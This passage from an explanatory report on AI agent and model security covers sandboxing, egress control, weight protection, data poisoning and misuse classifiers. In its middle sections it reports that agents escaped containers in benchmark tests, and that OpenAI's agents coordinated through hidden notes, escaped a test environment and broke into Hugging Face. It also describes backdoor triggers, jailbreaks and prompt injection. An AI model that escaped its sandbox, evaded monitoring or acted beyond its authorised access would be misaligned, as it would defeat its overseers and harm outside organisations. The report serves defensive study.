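| Container, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel | The kernel, the software that runs containers, or a setting that hands the container the host's powers |
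| Micro virtual machine (microVM), with its own kernel and very few simulated devices | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor, one of the few devices, or the processor's own separation |
| Full virtual machine, with its own kernel and many simulated devices | The hypervisor and the hardware | The same parts, but with more device code in which to find a flaw |
| Physically separate network | No machine or cable | Someone carries data across, or overlooks a connection |

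A microVM offers most of the isolation of a full virtual machine and starts quickly enough that each task can have a new one. Docker's *Isolation layers*, the documentation for a product that runs coding agents, describes giving every agent a microVM because, unlike a container, a microVM does not share the host's kernel. Physical separation is the strongest option in the table, but most agents could not do their work under it, including one that has to send payment orders to a bank.

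*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) cites the NCSC's advice that standard containers generally don't provide a strong boundary on their own. The NCSC treats a hypervisor as the minimum and recommends running a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary privileges. Much open-source agent software still relies on ordinary containers because they are fast and work with existing tools.

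The manufacturing company's PDF converter is easy to isolate. It can run in a microVM that receives one file, returns text, and has no network connection or login keys. An intruder who took over the converter could then falsify the text of an invoice, which the company should treat as untrusted anyway, but could not reach the mailbox or the bank.

### Files, networks and secrets

Suppose a company's programmers give a coding agent a microVM, unrestricted internet access and a key to the company's cloud account. A hidden instruction on a web page tells the agent to send the key to an attacker. The agent sends it in a single request, and the attacker uses it to delete the company's servers. The attack succeeds even though the virtual machine works correctly and nothing escapes from it.

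*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scoring system for such products by the developer georgebuilds, calls this combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable keys "a false sense of security". It also calls the combination the most common set-up, but cites no survey. The criticism holds however common the set-up is, because the virtual machine protects the host, while the things the company cares about most, such as its bank account, are often elsewhere.

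Egress control limits what data a system can send over the network and where it can send it. Some methods of enforcing it are much stronger than others. The weakest is a setting that directs programs' traffic through a filter, since a program can ignore the setting and open its own connection. A filter in the host's kernel or hypervisor applies to every connection but can only filter by address. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can distinguish a request to read a record from a request to delete it. If the sandbox has no network device, programs inside it cannot bypass the filter by opening their own network connections.

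A list of permitted addresses is only as safe as the services on it. The procurement agent needs the mail server, the vendor database, the contract archive, the bank and the server that runs its model. Blocking everything else would stop it from contacting an attacker's website. But the mail server can deliver a message to anyone, so the agent still needs its limit on whom it may email.

Secrets are safest outside the sandbox. Docker's product keeps login details on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent never holds these details, but a hijacked agent can still send any request that the proxy accepts, so authorisation outside the model remains necessary.

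Files that an agent changes inside a sandbox can cause harm when people use them outside it. By default, Docker's sandbox product gives the agent write access to the programmer's project folder, so the agent could alter a script that the programmer later runs on the host. A separate mode has the agent work on a private copy, so the programmer can review the changes before using them.

Limits on processor time, memory and disk space stop a runaway program from taking down the host. The host has to enforce them, since an agent with administrator rights inside the sandbox could remove any limit set there.

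### Scoring a coding agent

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy divides protection into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- **0:** no enforcement.
- **1:** cooperative, so the program can ignore or bypass it.
- **2:** enforced by separate software that the program cannot bypass from inside.
- **3:** enforced by the kernel in a way that nobody can weaken during the session.
- **4:** structural, meaning that the thing to protect or attack does not exist inside the sandbox, or that the hardware keeps it apart.

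The full rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* give a score for each common mechanism. The next table applies them to the company's coding agent with its original settings and with tighter ones.

| Layer | Original settings | Score | Tighter settings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | MicroVM | 4 | MicroVM | 4 |
| Resource limits | Fixed processor, memory and disk | 4 | The same | 4 |
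| Files | Fresh system with the project folder added | 4 | The same | 4 |
| Network | Unrestricted | 0 | Kernel filter with a list of permitted addresses | 3 |
| Credentials | The agent can read every key | 0 | A proxy outside the sandbox adds them | 4 |
| Actions | A programmer approves commands | No score | Software checks each action against a policy | 2 |
| Audit | Records of when each session starts and stops | 1 | A log of every command | 2 |

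Human approval gets no score because a person, not the sandbox, provides the protection. For comparison, georgebuilds gives Claude Code on a programmer's own machine 3 each for compute, files and network, 2 each for actions and audit, and 1 for credentials, with no score for resource limits.

The taxonomy is useful mainly because it shows which scores are zero. An average would hide the zeros, and the ratings that the rules derive from the scores partly hide them too. With the original settings, the rules rate protection against data theft as "partial" because only the file layer passes the required level. Yet a single outgoing request could leak everything in the project folder and every key.

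The scores also depend partly on judgement. The rules give 0 when an agent can see all credentials, but georgebuilds gave 1 to E2B, a cloud sandbox whose agents can read their keys freely. Many scores rest on vendors' documentation, which counts as preliminary evidence under the rules. The taxonomy is one developer's first version and has not yet had community review, and nobody has shown that products with higher scores suffer fewer breaches. A network score of 3 means that an agent would find the filter hard to bypass, but the services behind the filter may still be unsafe to reach.

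### Can models escape from containers?

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models break out of containers. The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known, deliberately planted weakness. Four concern orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the software that runs containers and the privileges it grants, and six concern the kernel.

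The test nests one sandbox inside another for safety. The model works in a container, which runs in a virtual machine with no known weakness. The virtual machine holds a file with a secret text, which the model can read only by escaping the container. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

Each model made five attempts at every scenario. The first group of models could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table gives the average success rate in each layer, calculated from the published results for individual scenarios.

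| Model | Token limit | Orchestration | Container software | Kernel | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30% | 90% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 25% | 93% | 67% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% | 84% |

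The benchmark doesn't show that orchestration is the strongest layer, although the results make it look that way. Three of the four orchestration scenarios are among the five that experts rated hardest, while the three easiest scenarios all involve container software. Difficulty explains the results better than the layer does. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped every time in the six easiest scenarios, which an expert could solve in half an hour or less. Most of these scenarios involved simple configuration mistakes, the kind programmers make when they set up an agent in a hurry.

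Newer models do better partly because of the larger token limit, since success in the first tests rose steadily with the number of tokens. Even so, Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 scenarios, months after the best models had succeeded in about half of their attempts. GPT-5.2, however, succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts, well below the older GPT-5, and in most of its failures it stopped before it ran out of tokens.

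In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the agent's work and attract attention. Counting it this way is reasonable only if someone investigates the crash. An operator who restarts crashed sandboxes automatically may give the agent another attempt.

Models also found four routes that the researchers had not planned. Two used default logins that the researchers had left in the virtual machine and then changed. If specialists building a test of isolation can overlook a default login, the manufacturing company's administrators could easily do the same.

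The results show that capable models usually find known security holes, often for about a dollar an attempt in the first tests. Every scenario contained a hole, the model was told to find it, and nobody was watching for alerts, so the percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a well-kept container. The results also provide little evidence about unknown holes, which the benchmark leaves out, or about the hypervisor.

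### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

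The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. Some needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, a package store that could reach the internet. Lampson's second rule forbids this arrangement, because the confined agents could call a program that was not confined and turned out not to be trustworthy.

The breach had a long history:

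- **May:** Agents in training runs left notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' heavy use made Artifactory crash. Staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.
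- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again through flaws that nobody had known about.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents used login details they had found online, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to break in.
- **19 and 20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They downloaded four private code repositories, took login details for internal services and read some private data. They also misused one account at another company and took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

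No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that they were looking for solutions to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. The longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the exchange. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

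Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the days from 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI itself rather than on independent evidence, although it reflects badly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and failed to act on them.

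Stronger containers alone would not have prevented the breach, because the decisive weakness was in Artifactory, a permitted service. On 9 July, two agents gained control of the virtual machine around their containers. When one of them tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it then went through Artifactory. Other agents had already reached the internet that way on 8 July.

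After the attack, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for research workloads of this kind, but it also removed Artifactory from the environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Dangerous workloads now have two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to attack these controls regularly and is building a faster way to halt tests. It stopped all work with the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment, meaning the training of models to act as their developers intend, as a failure of security.

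### A breached boundary, a missing one and excessive access

At OpenAI, the agents broke through an existing boundary. The flaws they used on 8 July were unknown, so patching could not have removed them in time. A second barrier that doesn't depend on the same service can help in such a case. If the company's converter escaped its microVM through an unknown flaw, a network filter on a different machine could still stop it from reaching the bank.

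Sometimes the boundary that everyone relies on is missing. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The remedy is to check, before the agent starts, that the sandbox blocks what its owner believes it blocks, since better hypervisors would not help with this problem. The taxonomy's rules come with a small program that runs inside a sandbox and safely tests whether it can open files and connections. The manufacturing company could use the same approach to confirm that a trial version of the invoice agent cannot reach the real bank account.

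An agent can also cause harm without crossing any boundary, by using its access for something nobody authorised. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In May, OpenAI's agents set up their message exchange without exploiting any flaw, using a login that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. Another agent, which was allowed to browse the web, found a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login token and used it to search for a file.

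A sandbox enforces whatever access its owner grants, so this last kind of failure calls for least privilege, which means granting the agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's agents often left their assigned task when they could not solve it, so it also helps to give an agent a way to report that a task is impossible, although the agent would still have to choose to use it.

### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

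OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved differently. In preliminary experiments, a model given the standing instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym less than 1 per cent as often as in the original set-up. Automatic review by a second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI examined.

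OpenAI designed these tests itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave too many cases when agents run thousands of times, and standing instructions cannot replace a network filter.

Other conditions made the breach more likely than it would be in ordinary office work. The tests asked the models to attack software, included many tasks that may be impossible, and in some cases allowed far more computation than OpenAI's products do. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence. An agent that pays invoices has much less reason to look for holes in its sandbox.

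But a similar incident could happen outside the laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with its safeguards on, also took part and ran code on a Hugging Face server. The infrastructure was ordinary too, since many companies have a package store that every program can reach with the same login. In ordinary use, an attacker could hide an instruction in a document the agent reads, giving it the motive that the test supplied here.

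The company should therefore test its own sandbox with an agent instructed to escape, as Marchand and colleagues recommend. It can place a harmless file outside the sandbox and see whether the agent reads it. If the agent fails to escape, the result is reassuring only for the model, token limit, tools and connections used in the test, so the company would need to repeat the test when any of these change.

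## Protecting weights, data and components

A sandbox limits what an agent or a hijacked tool can reach. It does not stop an administrator from copying the model, and it cannot repair a model that someone altered before the company installed it. Theft (a failure of confidentiality) and tampering (a failure of integrity) harm different people.

If a thief copies the weights behind the invoice agent, the main victim is the developer, whose product now runs on machines it doesn't control. The theft may also harm the public, for example if the model is good at hacking. The manufacturing company can keep paying invoices as before, but if it trained the model further on its own contracts, the weights may reveal some of the terms. Tampering mostly harms the company, because an altered model might pay the wrong account. This risk is just as serious when anyone can download the weights freely, even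 though theft no longer matters.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Nobody can cancel stolen weights the way the company cancelled the agent's stolen login key. Weights are a file, and a thief can run it on their own computers without contacting the developer, who then cannot monitor, correct or switch off that copy of the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. These prices are old, but the gap between them explains why weights are worth stealing. The report counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral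 in 2024.

A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model on relatively few examples is enough to stop it refusing harmful requests, while leaving its other abilities intact. A cleverly worded prompt may achieve the same for one conversation, but the retrained model stays unrestricted and the thief can share it.

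### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
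| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight layers |

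RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgement rather than tests. The levels cover only theft, so a developer could reach SL5 and still train its model on poisoned data.

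A model is only as well protected as its least protected copy. If the developer keeps its copy at SL3 and a manufacturing company that uses the model keeps another at SL1, a thief will target the manufacturer's copy. Developers who let customers run a model on the customers' own servers therefore have to set security requirements for those customers.

Little public evidence shows which level developers have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She noted that nobody states this publicly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which applies a similar scale to the know-how behind models, says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the scale's lower levels.

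Developers have published more about their plans. According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI has called for stronger hardware protection in AI chips, Anthropic has co-published a paper on confidential computing, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. These plans don't show which protections are in place today. Gekker and colleagues add that auditors and regulators lack practical ways to check whether a company meets a security standard, so a company's public claim to meet one would be hard to verify.

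SL5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its acknowledgements include the heads of security at OpenAI and several current or former security staff of other developers.

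RAND defined the security levels by the attackers they should stop, so a developer's level can drop as attackers become more capable, even if its defenses stay the same. AISI's tests suggest that AI might give an ordinary criminal group the skills of a state agency. If it does, measures that were enough for SL3 in 2024 may no longer be enough.

### Confidential computing

A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read.

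Suppose the developer wants the manufacturing company to run the model without being able to copy it.

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key.
2. The company's server starts the protected environment and loads the program that will run the model.
3. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash, together with a fresh random number from the developer, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called remote attestation.
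4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this environment can open.
5. The environment decrypts the weights, runs the model and lets only the answers out.

If an administrator changes the program so that it also saves the weights to a disk, the hash changes and the program does not receive the key. When the company rents a model in someone else's cloud, it can use the same method to check that the provider's staff cannot read its invoices.

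In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production. Cloud providers and chip makers now sell it, but Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Attestation, for example, has no common standard, so a developer has to write separate checks for different makers' chips.

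Attestation shows which program is running, but it doesn't show that the program is free of flaws. An approved program with a bug can leak the weights while its hash stays correct. Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which an attacker combines several individually permitted operations to send the weights out. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

The chip itself may also be vulnerable. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code verification, so a flaw there can undo both. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which matters when an AI model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the server. An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every later protection, so under the draft standard, buyers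 test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

Gekker and colleagues want engineers to build a "secure weight module" for the most dangerous models, a sealed device that holds the weights and can only run the model. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, so an attacker would have far fewer places to look for a flaw. They estimate that the complete device is several years away. Hardware firms estimate that developing resistance to tampering by states would alone take between 18 months and four years.

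### How a slow connection buys time

Weights are much larger than most of the data a model sends out, so a cap on outgoing traffic can slow a thief without disturbing normal work. Sending *S* bytes over a connection of *B* bits per second takes 8*S*/*B* seconds. One terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, so a thief could finish over a weekend, before staff return. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

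Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls all the software still cannot raise it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and not much of a burden, while others thought it would not stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

Scale may explain part of the disagreement. At one megabit a second, a link carries 125,000 bytes each second, or very roughly 30,000 tokens of English text, which is far more than one invoice agent produces, but a developer that serves millions of people needs much more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the protected area and sending out only results. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

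The cap slows theft but does not prevent it, and 93 days is an upper estimate. A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs only about 23 days, and one who finds a second, uncapped connection can bypass the cap entirely. A three-month delay is also of little use without monitoring, since RAND notes that most long-running covert intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

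The cap is much more useful with monitoring. Suppose the agent normally sends 50 megabytes a day. A thief who uses the full megabit per second sends 10.8 gigabytes a day, over 200 times as much, and a simple count of outgoing bytes would reveal the theft. The thief could try to stay hidden by sending only an extra 50 megabytes a day, but sending one terabyte would then take about 55 years.

Someone can still pass on some of a developer's know-how in a brief conversation, according to RAND's 2026 report. An attacker can also use distillation, asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. This doesn't require taking the weights, so neither a cap nor a sealed device prevents it. Limiting the number of questions per customer slows distillation, but Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem for many uses of AI.

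### From training data to running service

Tampering is possible long before the company installs a model and for as long as the agent runs.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Who has the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text for training | Web pages that teach the model a hidden response | Anyone who can publish or edit those pages |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples | The examples | Contractors and employees who write them |
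| Training and saving the model | The training program or the weights | An insider or intruder at the developer |
| Download and storage | The weights file | Whoever controls the download site or the company's server |
| Loading | The software that opens the file | Whoever publishes that software |
| Connecting tools | The converter's code or the text it returns | The converter's supplier |
| Daily use | Memory notes and stored documents | Anyone whose text the agent saves |

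The first three stages usually take place at the developer, where the company can ask questions but rarely check the answers. The company controls the later stages itself.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker who poisons training data usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests miss it because the testers don't know the phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

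*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

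With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent, which here would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. When they fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own past invoices therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a dishonest employee's additions.

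The study does not show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial model. Souly and colleagues placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

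Gibberish is also a fairly mild harm. An invoice agent that produced it would stop working, and somebody would notice. The company has more reason to fear a backdoor that changes the payee when an invoice contains a certain phrase, but this study doesn't show how many documents that would take. The result is still good evidence that developers should not rely on large datasets for protection.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to quarantine all outside data until automated checks and human reviewers have approved it. They concede that the best available automated checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Human review cannot make up for this in pretraining, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens.

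### Files, packages and stored text

Some attacks don't require any training. Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving data. A pickle file can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens it, so loading a malicious weights file can give an attacker control of the server. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, with no commands to run. The company can require a format like this and convert older files in a sandbox without a network connection. However, a file in a safe format can still contain poisoned weights.

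Programmers install most software packages by name, so attackers publish malicious packages whose names differ from a popular package's name by a single letter. Coding agents give attackers another opportunity, because models sometimes make up plausible names for packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for an agent to install it.

The code in a lookalike tool for agents can attack the server it runs on. The text the tool returns can also carry instructions to the model, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn. In one of their scenarios, an overloaded group of agents selects a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a neighbouring agent and expose sensitive stored documents.

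The usual remedy is a list of approved packages and tools, with the exact version and hash of each. The agent can install only what is on the list, from a store that the company runs. The store also needs protection, as OpenAI learned when its agents reached the internet through one.

A retrieval store is a collection of documents. The agent's software searches it for passages relevant to the current task and copies them into the context window. An attacker who can add one document to the store can influence every task that retrieves it, even without access to the weights. For example, if a vendor uploads a file on "payment procedures" with a false account number, the agent may keep retrieving it for months.

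Poisoned text of this kind is easier to remove than a backdoor, because the company can delete the file. Any memory notes based on the file would remain, so the company should record the source of every stored passage and note, then delete everything that came from a bad document. It can also keep dated copies of the store and restore one from before the attack.

### Proof of origin and proof of good behaviour

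To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of the weights file and signs it with a private key. The company recomputes the hash before loading the file and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If even one number has changed, the check fails. The company has to check every time it loads the file, because a check only at download would miss later changes.

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a component was made. For a program, it identifies the source code and the machine that built the program. For a model, it can also list the datasets, the training program and the earlier model the developer built on. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard these records are to forge, and RAND's SL4 calls for SLSA's third level for all software.

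A component list, or bill of materials, names every part of a product, including those from other suppliers. An AI version adds models, datasets and tools to the usual software packages. RAND introduces a software inventory at SL3. Thiergart and colleagues want contracts with subcontractors to include the same security duties, and want checks on the subcontractors' own suppliers, because a weakness can originate several companies down the supply chain.

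All of these show where a component came from. None shows that it behaves well, as four problems at the manufacturing company illustrate.

| Problem | Signature | Provenance record | Component list | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights on the company's server | The check fails | No help with the swapped file | No help | May miss a careful change |
| The developer trains on poisoned web pages | The check succeeds | Names the dataset but not the bad pages | Names the dataset | Miss the backdoor unless testers find the trigger |
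| The company installs a lookalike converter | Succeeds if the company accepts any valid signature | Shows an unfamiliar builder, if anyone looks | Shows the wrong name, if anyone looks | May miss it if the copy also converts files correctly |
| A researcher reports a flaw in a package inside the converter | The check succeeds | May name the package | Shows at once that the company is affected | Probably miss it |

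Poisoned training data is the hardest of the four, because a model can contain a backdoor even when the developer is honest, the signature is valid and the provenance record is true. A company can't use provenance to detect a poisoned dataset in advance, but once it learns that a dataset is poisoned, it can find out which of its models used it.

Gekker and colleagues, who asked more than 20 experts to rank the field's priorities, put better methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. They write that data poisoning and distillation do not fit existing audit procedures, and that reliable tools don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI. Checking whether a model's internal behaviour matches what its developer claims may need research breakthroughs. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and security tests to AI developers, and the paper discloses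 that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. But Thiergart and colleagues also call detecting poisoned data an open problem, though Irregular staff contributed to that draft too. Souly and colleagues ask for research on finding backdoors in finished models.

The manufacturing company therefore has to run a model it cannot fully inspect. A valid signature justifies loading the file but not giving the model more access. The bank's payment limits still apply if the model is backdoored, and so does the rule that accounts come only from the vendor records, because neither depends on why the model requested a payment.

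## Filters, monitoring, human approval and recovery

The invoice agent can still pay a bill twice even with payment limits and trusted vendor records. A company can use filters, monitoring and human approval to catch some harms while the agent runs, but it also needs a way to undo or contain the harms it misses.

### Filters for dangerous requests

A misuse classifier is a second model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks any that ask for or give dangerous help. Developers also train the main model to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the training. Classifiers add a separate layer of protection, used mainly for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

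*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for filtering requests and answers. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each subject, and engineers train two classifiers on them. One checks the request, and the other rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

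Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a guarded AI model, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The test focused on finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions, because an amateur building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

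The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a commercial product. Anthropic then trained a more lenient version to block requests about chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks rather than human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each answer together with the request. To save computing, a lightweight check runs on all traffic, using numbers the main model has already calculated, and only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent goes to a full classifier.

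| | Prototype, 2025 | Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People, 3,200 to 7,400 hours | Automated | People, about 1,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | No universal jailbreak, one serious weakness |
| Ordinary requests refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
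| Added computing | More than the chemical-weapons version | 23.7% | 3.5% of what the previous generation added |

The evidence that the successor costs less is stronger than the evidence that it resists attacks better. Attackers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but would have found one or none by chance about 11% of the time. Specialists outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product.

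The manufacturing company gains little from such classifiers because they recognise dangerous subjects, and a payment request with a false account number looks like any other. Filters against injected instructions would suit it better, but they have the weaknesses that adaptive attackers exposed. The company also runs the model on its own servers, so it would have to install any classifier itself.

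### What to log

If the agent pays the wrong account, Maria will need the software's record of what happened to find out why. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. A useful log for the invoice agent would contain at least the following:

| Record | Question it answers after a wrong payment |
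|---|---|
| All text in the context window, with its source | Did the invoice contain hidden instructions? |
| Version of the model and the standing instructions | Did a recent update change the agent's behaviour? |
| Each tool request and result, in full | Did the converter misread the account number? |
| Each policy decision and the credential used | Why did the software allow the payment? |
| Each approval, with what the screen showed | Could Maria have noticed the error? |
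| Changes to memory and permissions | Could the same error affect other invoices? |

The agent must not be able to change this log. An agent with write access could delete the evidence of its mistake, and so could anyone who hijacked it. The update agent did this kind of damage when it deleted the firewall logs. The software that runs the tools should write the entries and send them to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits.

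The agent's explanations are also worth recording, but only as unverified claims. If the agent reports that it checked a purchase order and the log contains no such lookup, the mismatch alone is reason to raise an alarm. The agencies recommend checking for such discrepancies automatically.

Even a complete log of the company's own systems misses what happens on a supplier's servers. If the PDF converter sends invoices to a stranger from those servers, the log shows only a normal conversion. The log also collects contract prices and account numbers in one place, so the company has to restrict who can read it and keep login keys out of it.

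### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

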